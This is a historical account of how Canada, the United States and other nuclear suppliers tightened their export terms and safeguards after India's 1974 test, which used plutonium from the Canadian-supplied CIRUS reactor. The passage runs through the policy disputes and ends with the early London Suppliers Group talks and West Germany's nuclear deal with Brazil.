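# How nuclear suppliers tightened export rules after India's 1974 test

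## What India was supplied with, and what it had promised

Nuclear suppliers are states that sell or give other states reactors, reactor fuel and related equipment. Since the 1950s they have asked recipients to promise peaceful use, because reactors built for research or electricity also make plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device beneath the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had given India as aid and that used heavy water from the United States. The Indian government called the blast a peaceful nuclear explosion, meaning one for civil purposes such as mining or excavation.

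In the two decades after India's 1974 test, the supplier states tightened the terms of nuclear trade. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. Seven exporting governments began meeting in London in 1975 as the London Suppliers Group, now the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The US Congress made export law stricter in 1978, and in 1992 the suppliers agreed to sell only to states that accept inspection of all their nuclear work. The contracts that Canada and the United States had signed with India between 1956 and 1966 were much looser.

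### How a reactor makes plutonium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. When uranium-235 atoms split in a reactor, they release neutrons. Some of these neutrons split more atoms, while uranium-238 absorbs others and then decays over a few days into plutonium-239. The chain reaction keeps going only if something slows the neutrons down. Heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, does this while absorbing so few neutrons that the reactor can run on natural uranium. India had its own uranium but no plant for enrichment (raising the share of uranium-235), so a heavy-water reactor suited it well. Once Indian engineers had learned to make the fuel rods, they needed no foreign fuel.

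Plutonium can't be used in a weapon while it remains in used reactor fuel. *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks* (Rajaraman, 2008) puts the plutonium content of CIRUS fuel at about 0.9 kilograms per tonne, with the rest being uranium and intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium from the used fuel, so a state needs a reprocessing plant as well as a reactor to produce plutonium for a bomb. India opened a reprocessing plant in 1964 at Trombay, the same site as CIRUS. It could treat 30 tonnes of fuel a year, while CIRUS discharged only about 10.

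CIRUS produced 40 megawatts of heat, so it would have generated 40 × 365 = 14,600 megawatt-days in a year of continuous operation. Rajaraman estimates 0.9 grams of weapon-grade plutonium per megawatt-day, which gives about 13 kilograms. Because reactors do not run continuously, he assumes 70 per cent of capacity for the years up to 1991, which lowers the figure to about 9 kilograms a year.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity". Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading this as the minimum needed for a bomb. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", including an allowance for losses in manufacture. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4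 kilograms. CIRUS made enough plutonium for one device every ten or eleven months by the IAEA's figure, or about every five months by the American one. The running rate changes these intervals but not the general result. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn gave a range of 6.6 to 10.5 kilograms a year for a reactor running at 50 to 80 per cent of capacity.

Canadian officials reached a similar estimate by a different method. Two weeks after the test, the US embassy in Ottawa told the State Department (1974) that the Canadians put India's stock of weapon-grade plutonium at between 50 and 100 kilograms, but called this closer to a guess. It added that the official who made the estimate privately thought the upper end more likely. Ten years of production at 9 kilograms a year would give 90 kilograms, though some of that would still have been in fuel that had to cool before reprocessing. Accounts of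 the 1974 device put its core at about 6 kilograms, so India had used a small part of the plutonium it could have had.

Weapon-makers take fuel out of a reactor early because the longer it stays in, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into heavier isotopes that can set a bomb off too soon. CIRUS ran its fuel to about 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne, whereas India's power reactors, according to Rajaraman, ordinarily run theirs to about 6,700. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022), drawing on declassified American papers, reports that Canadian inspectors who visited CIRUS in June 1968 noticed the light irradiation and estimated that India could make up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year. Low irradiation proves little by itself in a research reactor, whose operators are not trying to sell electricity, but Canada could tell from it, six years before the test,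 that the fuel was suitable for making weapons plutonium.

### The terms of supply

Canada and India signed the CIRUS agreement on 28 April 1956 under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme for Asia. According to the archive summary *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would supply a research reactor of its NRX type and pay the external costs of designing, manufacturing and installing it, while India would provide the site, labour and local materials. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but Canada obtained no right to inspect it. The newsreel commentary in Learning on Screen's *Canada/India Atom Plant* told cinema audiences that once the reactor ran "India will have complete control".

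Some histories include CIRUS in the story of CANDU, the Canadian power reactor design. Bratt (1998), in *CANDU or CANDON'T*, presents it as the start of Canada's CANDU sales. But CIRUS was a research reactor that generated no electricity, and Canada asked India to promise far more when it sold the country CANDUs.

A separate letter, which both governments kept secret, covered the fuel for CIRUS. A Canadian diplomat, Harry Williamson, showed it to American officials in April 1960, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records its terms. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements. India's own Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and make a physical audit once a year. If Canada asked, India would agree to a joint audit and a joint report. The audit would cover only plutonium from the Canadian elements, but the letter's drafters conceded that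 nobody could tell this plutonium from the rest, because the reactor would also hold Indian elements. India could keep the plutonium or offer it for sale, and Canada had first option on whatever India did not want. Canada was therefore already negotiating in 1960 over plutonium that would be available only if someone reprocessed the fuel.

The American official told Williamson he thought the Canadians "had no safeguards". The US contract for the CIRUS heavy water, made six weeks earlier on 16 March 1960, was little better. The clause that the State Department (1970) later quoted to its embassy in New Delhi limited the water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes" inside India and barred resale. It did not require inspections or mention the plutonium that the reactor would make with the water's help.

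Rajasthan was different. In December 1963 Canada agreed to help India build a CANDU power station there, and in 1966 the two added a second reactor. IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency, Canada and India* (1974) reproduces the terms. India promised peaceful use of the plutonium, as before, but now Canada could check:

- Canadian representatives had access on request to every part of the station, and to any other place that held its fuel, its plutonium or an equivalent amount.
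- India had to give advance notice of where used fuel was going, and send quarterly reports.
- The number of routine inspections of material stored outside the station rose with the amount. Up to 5 kilograms of plutonium meant one visit a year, and more than 60 meant access at all times.
- Station staff kept a double-entry ledger of all nuclear material.

Canada accepted the same duties for the Douglas Point station in Ontario, which made the bargain look mutual. The IAEA took over the inspections on 30 September 1971. From then on, India had to notify the IAEA at least two weeks before moving material to a new facility, and the IAEA's governing board could order India to correct any breach.

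Even these inspectors had doubts. After the 1974 test, Canadian officials who had visited the Rajasthan station privately told the American embassy that they knew of several fuel bundles removed at burnups well under 600 megawatt-days per tonne, and that they believed the station had added some material to India's weapon-grade stock. A CANDU changes fuel while running, so it is hard for a visitor to confirm how long any bundle has been inside. But the head of the company that designed the reactor said publicly that the material had not come from Rajasthan. Still, the inspectors could identify the bundles that worried them only because they had the right to inspect the station.

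### Why Canada settled for a promise

Bratt gives most weight to trade. In the mid-1950s Canada was a junior partner to the United States and Britain in nuclear energy and needed a foreign sale to show that its technology worked. India might become a regular customer and a testing ground for an unproven design. Because of the Cold War, Canadian officials also preferred that India learn nuclear engineering from Canada rather than the Soviet Union. They trusted India as a fellow Commonwealth member whose leaders were friendly with Canada's. Bratt quotes a Canadian official who later admitted, "We knew that reactor was naked". The official recalled that the commercial side kept insisting India would otherwise get what it wanted elsewhere.

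In 1960 Williamson explained Canada's position more by its existing commitment to the project than by its wish to make a sale. The head of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the state reactor company, had negotiated the fuel terms directly with Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, and Canada's foreign ministry learned of them afterwards. By the time safeguards came up, Williamson said, Canada was too committed to insist on them. If it had refused, he argued, the Indians would have finished the reactor alone and loaded it with Indian fuel, and Canada's reputation would have suffered if it then failed. He added that the original agreement dated from 1956, before anyone put much stress on safeguards (the IAEA itself began work only in 1957). The American official did not accept this, and replied that when Washington had left something out of a first agreement, it tried to put it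 into the next fuel contract.

That was a fair point, but it assumed that the buyer depended on the supplier's fuel. American reactors ran on enriched uranium, which India could not make, while CIRUS ran on natural uranium, which India could produce. Canada could have demanded inspection most easily before it handed over the reactor. By 1960 it was seeking terms on the fuel supply, which India might manage by itself.

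### Safeguards, the treaty and the first export list

Safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections, usually by the IAEA, that check whether nuclear material stays in declared peaceful use. The Rajasthan terms are an example of facility safeguards, which cover only an imported plant or material and what it produces. Full-scope safeguards cover all of a country's nuclear activities, whether imported or domestic. Under facility safeguards, a state can run an inspected power station and also an uninspected reactor and reprocessing plant, as India did. The IAEA still applies facility safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

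The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, made full-scope safeguards a general obligation. States without nuclear weapons that join it agree to accept these safeguards and not to acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive device. India refused to sign. In April 1968 the Canadian high commissioner took Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, a note arguing for the treaty. The State Department's *NPT Canadians Continue Efforts to Enlist Indian Adherence* (1968) reports that she told him the draft merely consolidated the position of the nuclear haves against the have-nots. She also would not rest India's security on other states' promises, which she said were too often broken.

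The NPT also barred its members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards applied. To decide which equipment this covered, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna from 1971 to 1974 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. They drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country. This group, the Zangger Committee, left large gaps. Its understandings were not legally binding. France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty and stayed out of the committee. The list covered equipment and materials but not technology as such, so a buyer could obtain drawings and training and build a reprocessing plant with its own parts without triggering safeguards. For buyers outside the NPT, the committee required only facility safeguards.

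### What "peaceful" meant

The NPT ruled out peaceful explosions for its members by forbidding them any nuclear explosive. India was not a member, and its promises on CIRUS had no such wording. Neither did the Rajasthan documents. They defined "effective kilograms", "improved" material and "enrichment", and counted depleted uranium at 0.00005 of its mass, but they never defined "peaceful purposes".

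India held that a nuclear explosion for civil ends was a peaceful use like any other. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India Nuclear Overview*, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri authorised theoretical work on an underground explosion "for Peaceful Purposes" in November 1964, ten years before the test. *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, recounts that India also argued openly for the right to such explosions during the NPT negotiations. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) is therefore only partly right to treat the label as a cover story that India needed because it had promised peaceful use. India had not invented the category either. The United States had its own programme, Plowshare, to dig and mine with nuclear explosives, and the note that Canada gave Mrs Gandhi in 1968 assured her that treaty members would share the benefits of "peaceful nuclear explosive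 technology" at nominal cost. India objected to the arrangement under which the weapon states would carry out the blasts for everyone else.

In a telegram of September 1970, the US State Department argued that the technology of a peaceful explosive cannot be told apart from that of a weapon, so developing one amounts to developing the other. On that view, using CIRUS plutonium in any explosive broke the heavy-water contract. The department also asked the New Delhi embassy, ten years after the sale, to find out whether the Indians realised that this was the American position. Washington then stated its position in a formal note handed to India on 16 November 1970, which named both CIRUS and the heavy water, according to the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974). India replied that it had no intention of making weapons and was free to use nuclear technology for any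 peaceful purpose.

The following year, Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Mrs Gandhi in a letter that Canada would reassess its nuclear cooperation with India if India used Canadian-supplied reactors or their plutonium for an explosive device. She replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements to fit a hypothetical case. Both suppliers had now stated how they read the agreements, and India had not accepted either reading.

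The State Department's intelligence bureau also predicted that India would probably argue that a "peaceful" device was consistent with its agreements. Fewer people expected a test soon. The State Department's *India's Nuclear Intentions* (1972) records that Lorne Gray, the head of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, who had negotiated the CIRUS fuel terms, returned from a visit in early 1972 convinced that there was "no chance" of one under Mrs Gandhi and her atomic energy chief.

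### The test of 18 May 1974

Mrs Gandhi authorised a test device in September 1972. Indian scientists and soldiers detonated it at 8.05 am on 18 May 1974, in a shaft at the Pokhran army range. India officially put the yield at 12 kilotons of TNT, but outside analysts using seismic records and the crater estimated about half that or less.

On the same day, Schneider (1974) reviewed the record for the American ambassador in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*. He wrote that if the plutonium had come from CIRUS, the United States had a problem with India over the 1960 contract, although the Indians "of course, do not agree with our interpretation". He found "no dissimulation" by Indian officials, who had said only that they were studying nuclear explosions.

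It is harder to say whether India diverted the plutonium than most accounts allow. At Rajasthan, diversion clearly means that an inspector finds less material than the ledger shows. At CIRUS there was only India's own bookkeeping, with a joint audit if Canada asked for one. Carnegie Endowment (2006) holds that India "cheated on its commitments". The best argument for this is that India used the reactor even though it had received the American interpretation of the commitments in writing three and a half years before the test, and Canada's more than two years before. But one party to a contract cannot normally fix the meaning of a word by letter a decade after signing, especially when the other party objects. The facts were also unclear. Three months after the test, American officials were still debating whether to ask India if American heavy water had been in the reactor when it made the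 plutonium.

Under India's reading, whether it kept its promise depended on its intent, which no inspector can measure. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the design work, told an Indian news agency that the device had been a bomb and the test not all that peaceful. If he was right, India broke its promise even as India understood it, but in 1974 nobody outside the programme could have proved that from the contract or the reactor. Canada froze its nuclear aid within days of the test, without waiting for proof.

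## Canada's cutoff of India and its new export policy

Mitchell Sharp, Canada's foreign minister, announced the freeze. *Canada's Re-engagement with India* (Rubinoff, 2002) reports that the cabinet backed it without dissent and also stopped all other aid to India except food, fertiliser and an agreement to roll over Indian debt. Sharp argued that "trust between the two countries was gone". The anti-nuclear Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (1996) recounts that Canadian staff stopped work on the second Rajasthan reactor, which did not start up until 1981. In February 1975 Mrs Gandhi told the Indian parliament that Canada had also cancelled an export permit for nuclear equipment, according to *Permit cancelled* (1975) in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. IAEA inspections at Rajasthan continued.

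The test came during a Canadian election campaign, and both main opposition parties attacked the government over it. Other exporters reacted more calmly. France sent India a congratulatory telegram but later retracted it, according to *Atomic Middle Power* (Khazaeli, 2018), a doctoral thesis on Canada's nuclear exports.

A month after the test, Sharp asked Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, how he could justify to Canadians sending India hundreds of millions in aid while India spent hundreds of millions on explosions. Kissinger conceded that American safeguards had been "lousy" as well, according to the archive summary of the *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion'* (1974). Sharp also asked what to tell the Argentines and the Egyptians, who were both seeking nuclear power. The matter was pressing for Canada, which had sold Argentina a reactor the year before. Sharp's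 deputy, A. E. Ritchie, said the question was also about protecting the NPT: "Not India, but the others."

### The requirements of December 1974

The government reviewed its nuclear trade and announced new terms in December 1974. They applied to every buyer, and Neil (2005), in *India’s Rise to Nuclear Power Status*, sets them out:

- Buyers had to promise not to use Canadian supplies in any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose.
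- They needed Canada's consent before passing Canadian supplies to another country.
- They needed its consent before reprocessing fuel that came from Canada or that had been in a Canadian-supplied plant, and before storing nuclear fuel or enriching it to high levels.
- They had to guard the plants and material to a set standard and accept safeguards on them.

Canada had lost its dispute with India over the meaning of "peaceful," and the promise about explosives settled the question for future buyers. The clause on reprocessing addressed the other weakness of the CIRUS terms, which was that India could keep the plutonium. The clause applied to Canadian reactors as well as Canadian fuel, so it also covered plutonium that a buyer made from its own uranium in one of those reactors.

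A right of consent lets a supplier refuse reprocessing before anyone separates the plutonium, whereas inspectors report missing material only after it has gone. But if the buyer breaks its word and reprocesses without asking, the supplier can do little except stop further supplies, which matters only if the buyer still needs them.

Ronald Stansfield, writing in the same volume as Neil, says Canada later extended its conditions to equipment that a buyer makes from Canadian technology or by reverse engineering. He complains that India had by then built eleven more reactors to the CANDU design without Canada's agreement and outside IAEA safeguards.

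### Two years of talks with India

Sharp had only suspended cooperation with India. Khazaeli, drawing on the historian George Perkovich, reports that Canada opened secret talks with India in August 1974, three months after the test, about restoring a reactor at Rajasthan. Canada could offer spare parts, heavy water, loans and the engineers to finish the second reactor. In return, it wanted India to accept the terms it was about to impose on all its other nuclear customers.

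India needed a settlement less than Canada might have hoped. It already had the blueprints, and the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility puts India's share of the work at 55 per cent for the first Rajasthan reactor and 75 per cent for the second. According to a retrospective in The Statesman, an Indian newspaper, the Indian government also still maintained that it had broken no agreement.

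CIRUS, which India still kept closed to inspectors, made agreement harder. Under the December 1974 terms, Canada would have gained a veto over reprocessing its fuel. India would have given up control of its bomb material in exchange for parts for a power station. Any settlement India could accept was therefore likely to be weaker than the terms Canada was asking of customers that had not tested a nuclear device.

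Officials nevertheless reached an agreement to resume nuclear assistance, subject to cabinet approval, and ministers considered it in 1976. Allan MacEachen, who had replaced Sharp after the 1974 election, led the opposition to a document his own department had written. Pierre Trudeau, the prime minister, "forcefully" supported it. Rubinoff calls Trudeau's behaviour highly unusual in a parliamentary system and says that nobody knows his motives, though he may have been playing devil's advocate. The cabinet rejected the agreement, and Canada formally ended its nuclear cooperation with India in May 1976.

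Rubinoff gives several reasons for the mood in Ottawa. Some ministers were still outraged, or deeply disappointed, at what they saw as Indian duplicity. In June 1975 Mrs Gandhi had declared a state of emergency and restricted civil liberties, which further damaged India's standing in Canada. Rubinoff also describes a "strong anti-India feeling" in the foreign ministry, which dated from quarrels between Canadian and Indian officers on the commission supervising the 1954 peace in Indochina. But that feeling cannot explain the vote, because the ministry's officials had drafted the settlement that the politicians rejected.

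There was a serious case for settling with India, because a supplier can keep asking a buyer for concessions while it still has something to withhold. Canada got no new safeguards from India by ending the relationship. The case against settling was that if Canada had resumed supplies after two years, other buyers such as Argentina or South Korea could have concluded that the penalty for a nuclear explosion was a two-year delay. Ritchie's remark to Kissinger suggests that officials had been thinking about those countries from the start.

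### Why Pakistan lost its supplies too

Pakistan had not exploded a nuclear device. In 1965 it had bought KANUPP, a small CANDU power reactor for Karachi, from Canadian General Electric on tighter terms than India had accepted for CIRUS. Agha Shahi, who negotiated for Pakistan, later recalled arguing that the terms were discriminatory. His superiors overruled him because they wanted the aid.

After the Indian test, Canada also asked Pakistan to accept the new requirements. Khazaeli writes that Canada wanted a binding commitment that Pakistan would not use plutonium from KANUPP in a nuclear device. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto visited Canada in 1976 and said that Pakistan would accept no further safeguards. Ten years earlier, he had declared that if India built a bomb, Pakistan would too, even if its people had to eat grass. Canadian politicians still remembered his public statements.

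Canada then told Pakistan to accept the safeguards or lose its supplies, and it cut Pakistan off when Bhutto's government refused. Neil dates the cutoff to May 1976, along with the break with India. Khazaeli dates it to December 1976, as does Martin in *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan*. The later date is more likely. Khazaeli quotes a Conservative member of parliament, Allen Lawrence, asking where a new safeguards statement left "the Pakistani supply", and his question appears in the parliamentary record two pages after the policy statement of 22 December 1976. He probably would not have asked if Canada had ended that supply in May.

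Canada stopped supplying India because of its 1974 test, but it cut off Pakistan for refusing to make commitments Canada wanted, even though inspectors already had access to Pakistan's Canadian reactor. Khazaeli writes that the cutoff may have strengthened a belief in Pakistan that Western governments treated its programme unfairly because it was a Muslim country.

### The policy of 22 December 1976

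Don Jamieson, by then foreign minister, announced in the House of Commons that under future contracts Canada would ship reactors and uranium to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state had ratified the NPT or otherwise accepted international safeguards on its entire nuclear programme. The December 1974 requirements also stayed in force. The only exception was for radioisotopes in medicine, farming, industry and other peaceful uses. Canada's representative in Vienna sent the text of the new policy to the IAEA, which circulated it to all its members as *Communication Received from Canada Regarding Its New Nuclear Export Policy* (1977).

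Jamieson explained that Canada already had binding assurances about its own supplies, but that these did not cover goods from other exporters or anything the buyer built itself. Under the 1974 terms, a country with a Canadian reactor, a French reactor and one it had built itself had to meet Canada's conditions only for the Canadian reactor and its fuel. It could have made weapons plutonium in the other two without breaking any promise to Canada. After December 1976, it had to open all three to inspectors before Canada would sign a new contract.

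The wider rule also dealt with indirect help. A country that buys Canadian uranium for an inspected power station can save its own uranium for an uninspected reactor, and engineers trained at the power station can go on to work at that reactor. Safeguards on the power station alone don't detect either kind of help, because no Canadian material leaves the site.

Jamieson added that the policy meant Canada would end nuclear shipments to any state without nuclear weapons that exploded a nuclear device. In 1971 Trudeau had warned Mrs Gandhi only that Canada would reassess its cooperation. The new policy stated the penalty in advance and applied even to explosives made entirely from a country's own material. A buyer could no longer avoid the penalty by arguing that the explosion was peaceful or that the contract did not forbid it.

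The policy applied only to new contracts, and it did not require states that already had nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards. It was also a government decision that a later government could change, as one did when Canada concluded a new nuclear agreement with India in 2012. James Gillies, a Conservative, had introduced a bill in 1976 that would have required parliament to ratify exports of nuclear equipment and technology, but the government declined to support it and said that its existing safeguards were adequate.

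### Pressure on existing customers

Canada began pressing its customers to join the NPT before it required them to. In March 1975, nearly two years before the requirement was announced, CIA analysts reported that Canada would make no nuclear deals with any country that had not ratified the treaty. This was close to what Canadian ministers were telling buyers.

The best evidence that suppliers' conditions encouraged countries to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) comes from Italy. In *The smiling Buddha effect*, O'Mahoney (2020) uses diplomatic cables to show that India's test had made Italian officials less willing to ratify. Roberto Ducci, a senior official in the Italian foreign ministry, had noticed that the United States went on supplying countries outside the treaty. When Trudeau visited Rome in March 1975, the Italians told him they wanted a contract for Canadian uranium.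 The Canadians promised only to give the request serious consideration once Italy had ratified the NPT and its safeguards agreement. The Italian Senate approved the treaty on 23 April, and Italy formally ratified it on 2 May. Aldo Moro, the prime minister, told an Italian ambassador that the Western countries supplying Italy's uranium had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification".

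The United States also pressed Italy, hinting that export credits for new nuclear power stations might depend on the treaty, so Canada was not solely responsible. The United States mostly relied on such hints because, O'Mahoney suggests, it had too many other interests at stake with its allies to threaten them openly, whereas Canada made uranium conditional.

South Korea had ordered a CANDU reactor in 1973. O'Mahoney finds that Canada made its supply of reactors conditional on South Korea ratifying the NPT, and that this threat led South Korea to ratify in early 1975. Many earlier scholars credited American pressure. Canada had leverage because South Korea relied on it for both the reactor and C$560 million in loans to pay for it.

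Argentina had ordered its reactor in the same year, and according to Bratt, Canada renegotiated the safeguards there as well. Argentina, however, stayed outside the NPT for another two decades. Canada finished the reactor, which began operating in 1984, under a contract that the 1976 rule did not cover.

Canada's largest confrontation was with its allies. It suspended uranium shipments to Japan and the European Community, and by early 1977 the Community was negotiating to resume them. Canada's December 1974 requirements were a greater obstacle than the NPT, which West Germany and Italy had ratified in May 1975 and Japan in June 1976. Japan and several European countries planned to reprocess used fuel and did not want to ask Canada's permission each time.

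France complicated Canada's talks with the European Community. It had nuclear weapons, had not joined the NPT and would not be bound by IAEA safeguards, according to *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord*, a February 1977 press report in Papers Past. Canada could not easily treat France separately, because nuclear material moved freely between Community members and uranium sold to a German utility could end up in a French plant. The Germans also had a deadline for delivering their uranium to the Soviet Union for enrichment.

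The negotiators had a compromise package by that February but took most of another year to finish. Canada and the Community settled in an exchange of letters dated 16 January 1978, with an interim arrangement on enrichment, reprocessing and storage. Shipments then resumed after a halt of about a year. A permanent text replaced the interim arrangement in 1981. Canada and Japan signed a protocol amending their own nuclear agreement in August 1978.

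### What it cost Canada

Bratt lists the immediate losses:

| Loss | Amount (C$ million) |
|---|---|
| Heavy water sales | 12 |
| Turbo generator for India | 6 |
| Fuel fabrication plant for Pakistan | 3.5 |
| Spare parts | more than 1 |
| Further loans for Rajasthan, frozen | 6.7 |
| Earlier loans, repaid at once | 8 |

The cancelled exports were worth about C$22.5 million. That total excludes the loans, because Canada kept the money it froze and lost at most some interest on the money repaid early. Canada lost far more, over C$130 million, on the first Argentine reactor, a sale that went ahead. The loan for that reactor allowed for no more than 25 per cent inflation, but Argentine inflation reached 300 per cent.

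The larger cost was lost business. Bratt includes supplies for the reactors India was building itself, a possible second reactor for Pakistan, a possible CANDU sale to Japan in the late 1970s, and a contract for a second Argentine power reactor, Atucha II, which went to a West German firm in 1979. A customer who buys a reactor depends on the seller for decades, and Canada had shown three times, in India, Pakistan and the uranium dispute, that it would change the terms after the sale. In its 1982 nuclear review, the government acknowledged that buyers consider how firmly the vendor's government stands behind a project.

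Khazaeli reports that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited thought it needed to sell at least two reactors a year to stay in business. Between 1974 and 1989 it sold two, both to Romania. The safeguards policy only partly explains the low sales, because reactor orders fell in most countries after the late 1970s.

Canada's safeguards rule probably hurt its attempt to sell Argentina the Atucha II reactor, but Bratt does not show that Canada would have won the contract without the rule. Because Argentina was outside the NPT, it could have bought a second Canadian reactor only by opening its whole nuclear programme to inspection, and it found a supplier that did not insist on this. The Canadian cabinet was also split over the sale because of the Argentine military government's torture and killings. One account describes some ministers as eager to sell the reactor immediately and others as unwilling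 to sell it at any price.

### Acting alone

Critics of the policy could repeat the commercial side's argument about India in the 1950s and 1960s, that if Canada refused, the buyer would go elsewhere and Canada would lose the sale without preventing anything. Atucha II fits this argument well, and so does India. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a critic of the nuclear industry, called the suspension a "relatively empty gesture" because the Indians no longer needed Canadian help. Others objected that the policy was too blunt. It made no exception for safety, so Canada would not supply parts or let its engineers advise the Indians and Pakistanis who ran Canadian-designed reactors. Neil reports that industry officials and safety engineers repeatedly asked for a safety exception, and that ministers refused until 1990.

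Jamieson had expected the commercial objection that buyers would go elsewhere. He told the Commons that Canada was prepared to accept the consequences of being "clearly ahead of other suppliers", and he hoped that its policy would be "a compelling example" to them. He also argued that Canada should take responsibility where it had the power to act, which meant its own exports. This argument held even if no other supplier followed and buyers did go elsewhere, because his aim was partly to keep Canada from contributing to another bomb.

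Other supplier states did not adopt Canada's condition until 1992, sixteen years later, but Italy and South Korea ratified the treaty within months of Canada's demand. Italy still needed Canadian uranium and South Korea a Canadian reactor, and the United States was also pressing them to ratify. Canada had less leverage over Argentina, which could turn to a West German supplier, and over India, which had learned to build the reactors itself.

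The policy was less reliable at identifying which buyers could be trusted. Romania qualified to buy its first CANDU in 1978 because it had ratified the NPT. Jamieson also thought a country in the Soviet orbit was unlikely to develop nuclear weapons. After the Romanian revolution of 1989, Canadian officials said that the new government had told them of "discrepancies of the past".

Canada alone was unlikely to stop a determined buyer from finding another supplier. Jamieson told the Commons that the policy would be fully effective only if Canada persuaded the other suppliers to adopt it. Canada had already urged them to do so in their joint meetings, but they had not agreed.

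## The London Suppliers Group and the dispute over full-scope safeguards

The joint meetings at which Canada pressed its policy came from an American proposal made almost eight weeks before India's test. On 25 March 1974, a committee of senior US officials recommended talks with the other countries that could sell enrichment and reprocessing technology. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) includes their report. The officials worried most about France, which stayed outside the Zangger Committee. They thought the committee's members might drop their safeguards rule if France sold listed goods without requiring safeguards.

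Stewart's *Finally a functional regime* (2025) traces the idea instead to a discussion between Kissinger and his planning staff on 31 July 1974. The March report shows that the proposal already existed, but it needed the test and Kissinger's backing to become policy. On 3 June, sixteen days after the explosion, Kissinger signed an order endorsing supplier talks, and in August he decided to go ahead. Washington was also negotiating reactor sales to Israel, Egypt and Iran, so it had to settle its terms soon in any case.

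Kissinger had been dismissive of the NPT under President Nixon. At a staff meeting on 2 August he argued that any new nuclear state would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, so those countries should share the work of preventing proliferation. He did not want Americans "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". Joint rules also had a commercial attraction, because a supplier that is alone in insisting on strict safeguards can lose the order to one that does not, as Canada later found in Argentina.

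His advisers offered him two formats, a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters or a large, publicised conference. He chose the small one, probably because fewer states would find it easier to agree. The invitations went to Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union. With them, in the autumn of 1974, went an American paper of five points:

- Suppliers would cooperate with states without nuclear weapons only under agreements on peaceful use, which in the American view ruled out peaceful nuclear explosions.
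- They would supply only under IAEA safeguards, which would also cover the nuclear material produced.
- They would show "special restraint" in selling weapons-grade material and the means of enrichment and reprocessing.
- They would require physical protection of materials and plants.
- They might set stricter conditions for regions where nuclear exports could add to the risk of conflict.

Under the third point, the Americans wanted any buyer of an enrichment or reprocessing plant to accept safeguards on its whole nuclear programme and to share ownership of the plant with other countries. A buyer of only a reactor would have faced neither demand. Even at the start, the United States was asking for less than Canada, which wanted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply for every listed item.

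### France's conditions and the sale to Brazil

By late December 1974 Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend the suppliers' meeting. Japan had not replied. West Germany would attend if all the key suppliers did, so its attendance depended on France. France could therefore decide whether the group would form.

American officials thought France had its own reasons to cooperate. It had nuclear weapons and did not want others to acquire them, it bought highly enriched uranium from the United States, and it was investing in enrichment plants that would lose customers if other countries learned to enrich uranium themselves. President Ford raised the matter with French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing when they met in Martinique that month. According to the State Department record, Kissinger told the French that he simply did not want "competition in safeguards", and Giscard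 agreed to send experts.

The experts met in early 1975. French officials feared that France would join what looked like a cartel of nuclear haves, then be isolated in the talks and look like a renegade. They also predicted that any agreement would be the "least common denominator". George Vest, who ran the State Department's bureau of politico-military affairs, conceded that such talks usually produced that result.

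West Germany, meanwhile, was negotiating a nuclear sale to Brazil. Vest, in *Action Memorandum From the Director of the Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs*, later listed up to eight power reactors, a fuel fabrication plant, a pilot reprocessing plant and cooperation in enrichment. Bandarra (2021), in *From Bonn with love*, describes the deal as the largest single export in German history, worth around 12 billion marks in the long run. The government expected it to create more than 100,000 jobs over fifteen years, while the chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, was trying to lift the country out of an economic crisis. The West German reactor builder KWU wanted a place in a market that the American firms General Electric and Westinghouse dominated.

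Brazil was outside the NPT and openly hostile to it. It wanted energy and its own nuclear industry, and it distrusted American promises of enriched uranium. In State Department's *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*, the US embassy in Brasília also cited "the attraction of an explosives option" as a motive. State Department's *Telegram 69772 From the Department of State* records that West Germany had asked Brazil to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities and to promise not to develop any explosives, and that Brazil had declined. In early April 1975 West German officials told an American delegation that Brazil would not buy the reactors without enrichment and reprocessing, and that their cabinet might decide within two weeks. In State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*, the delegation advised Washington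 to invite the suppliers within days if it wanted any delay.

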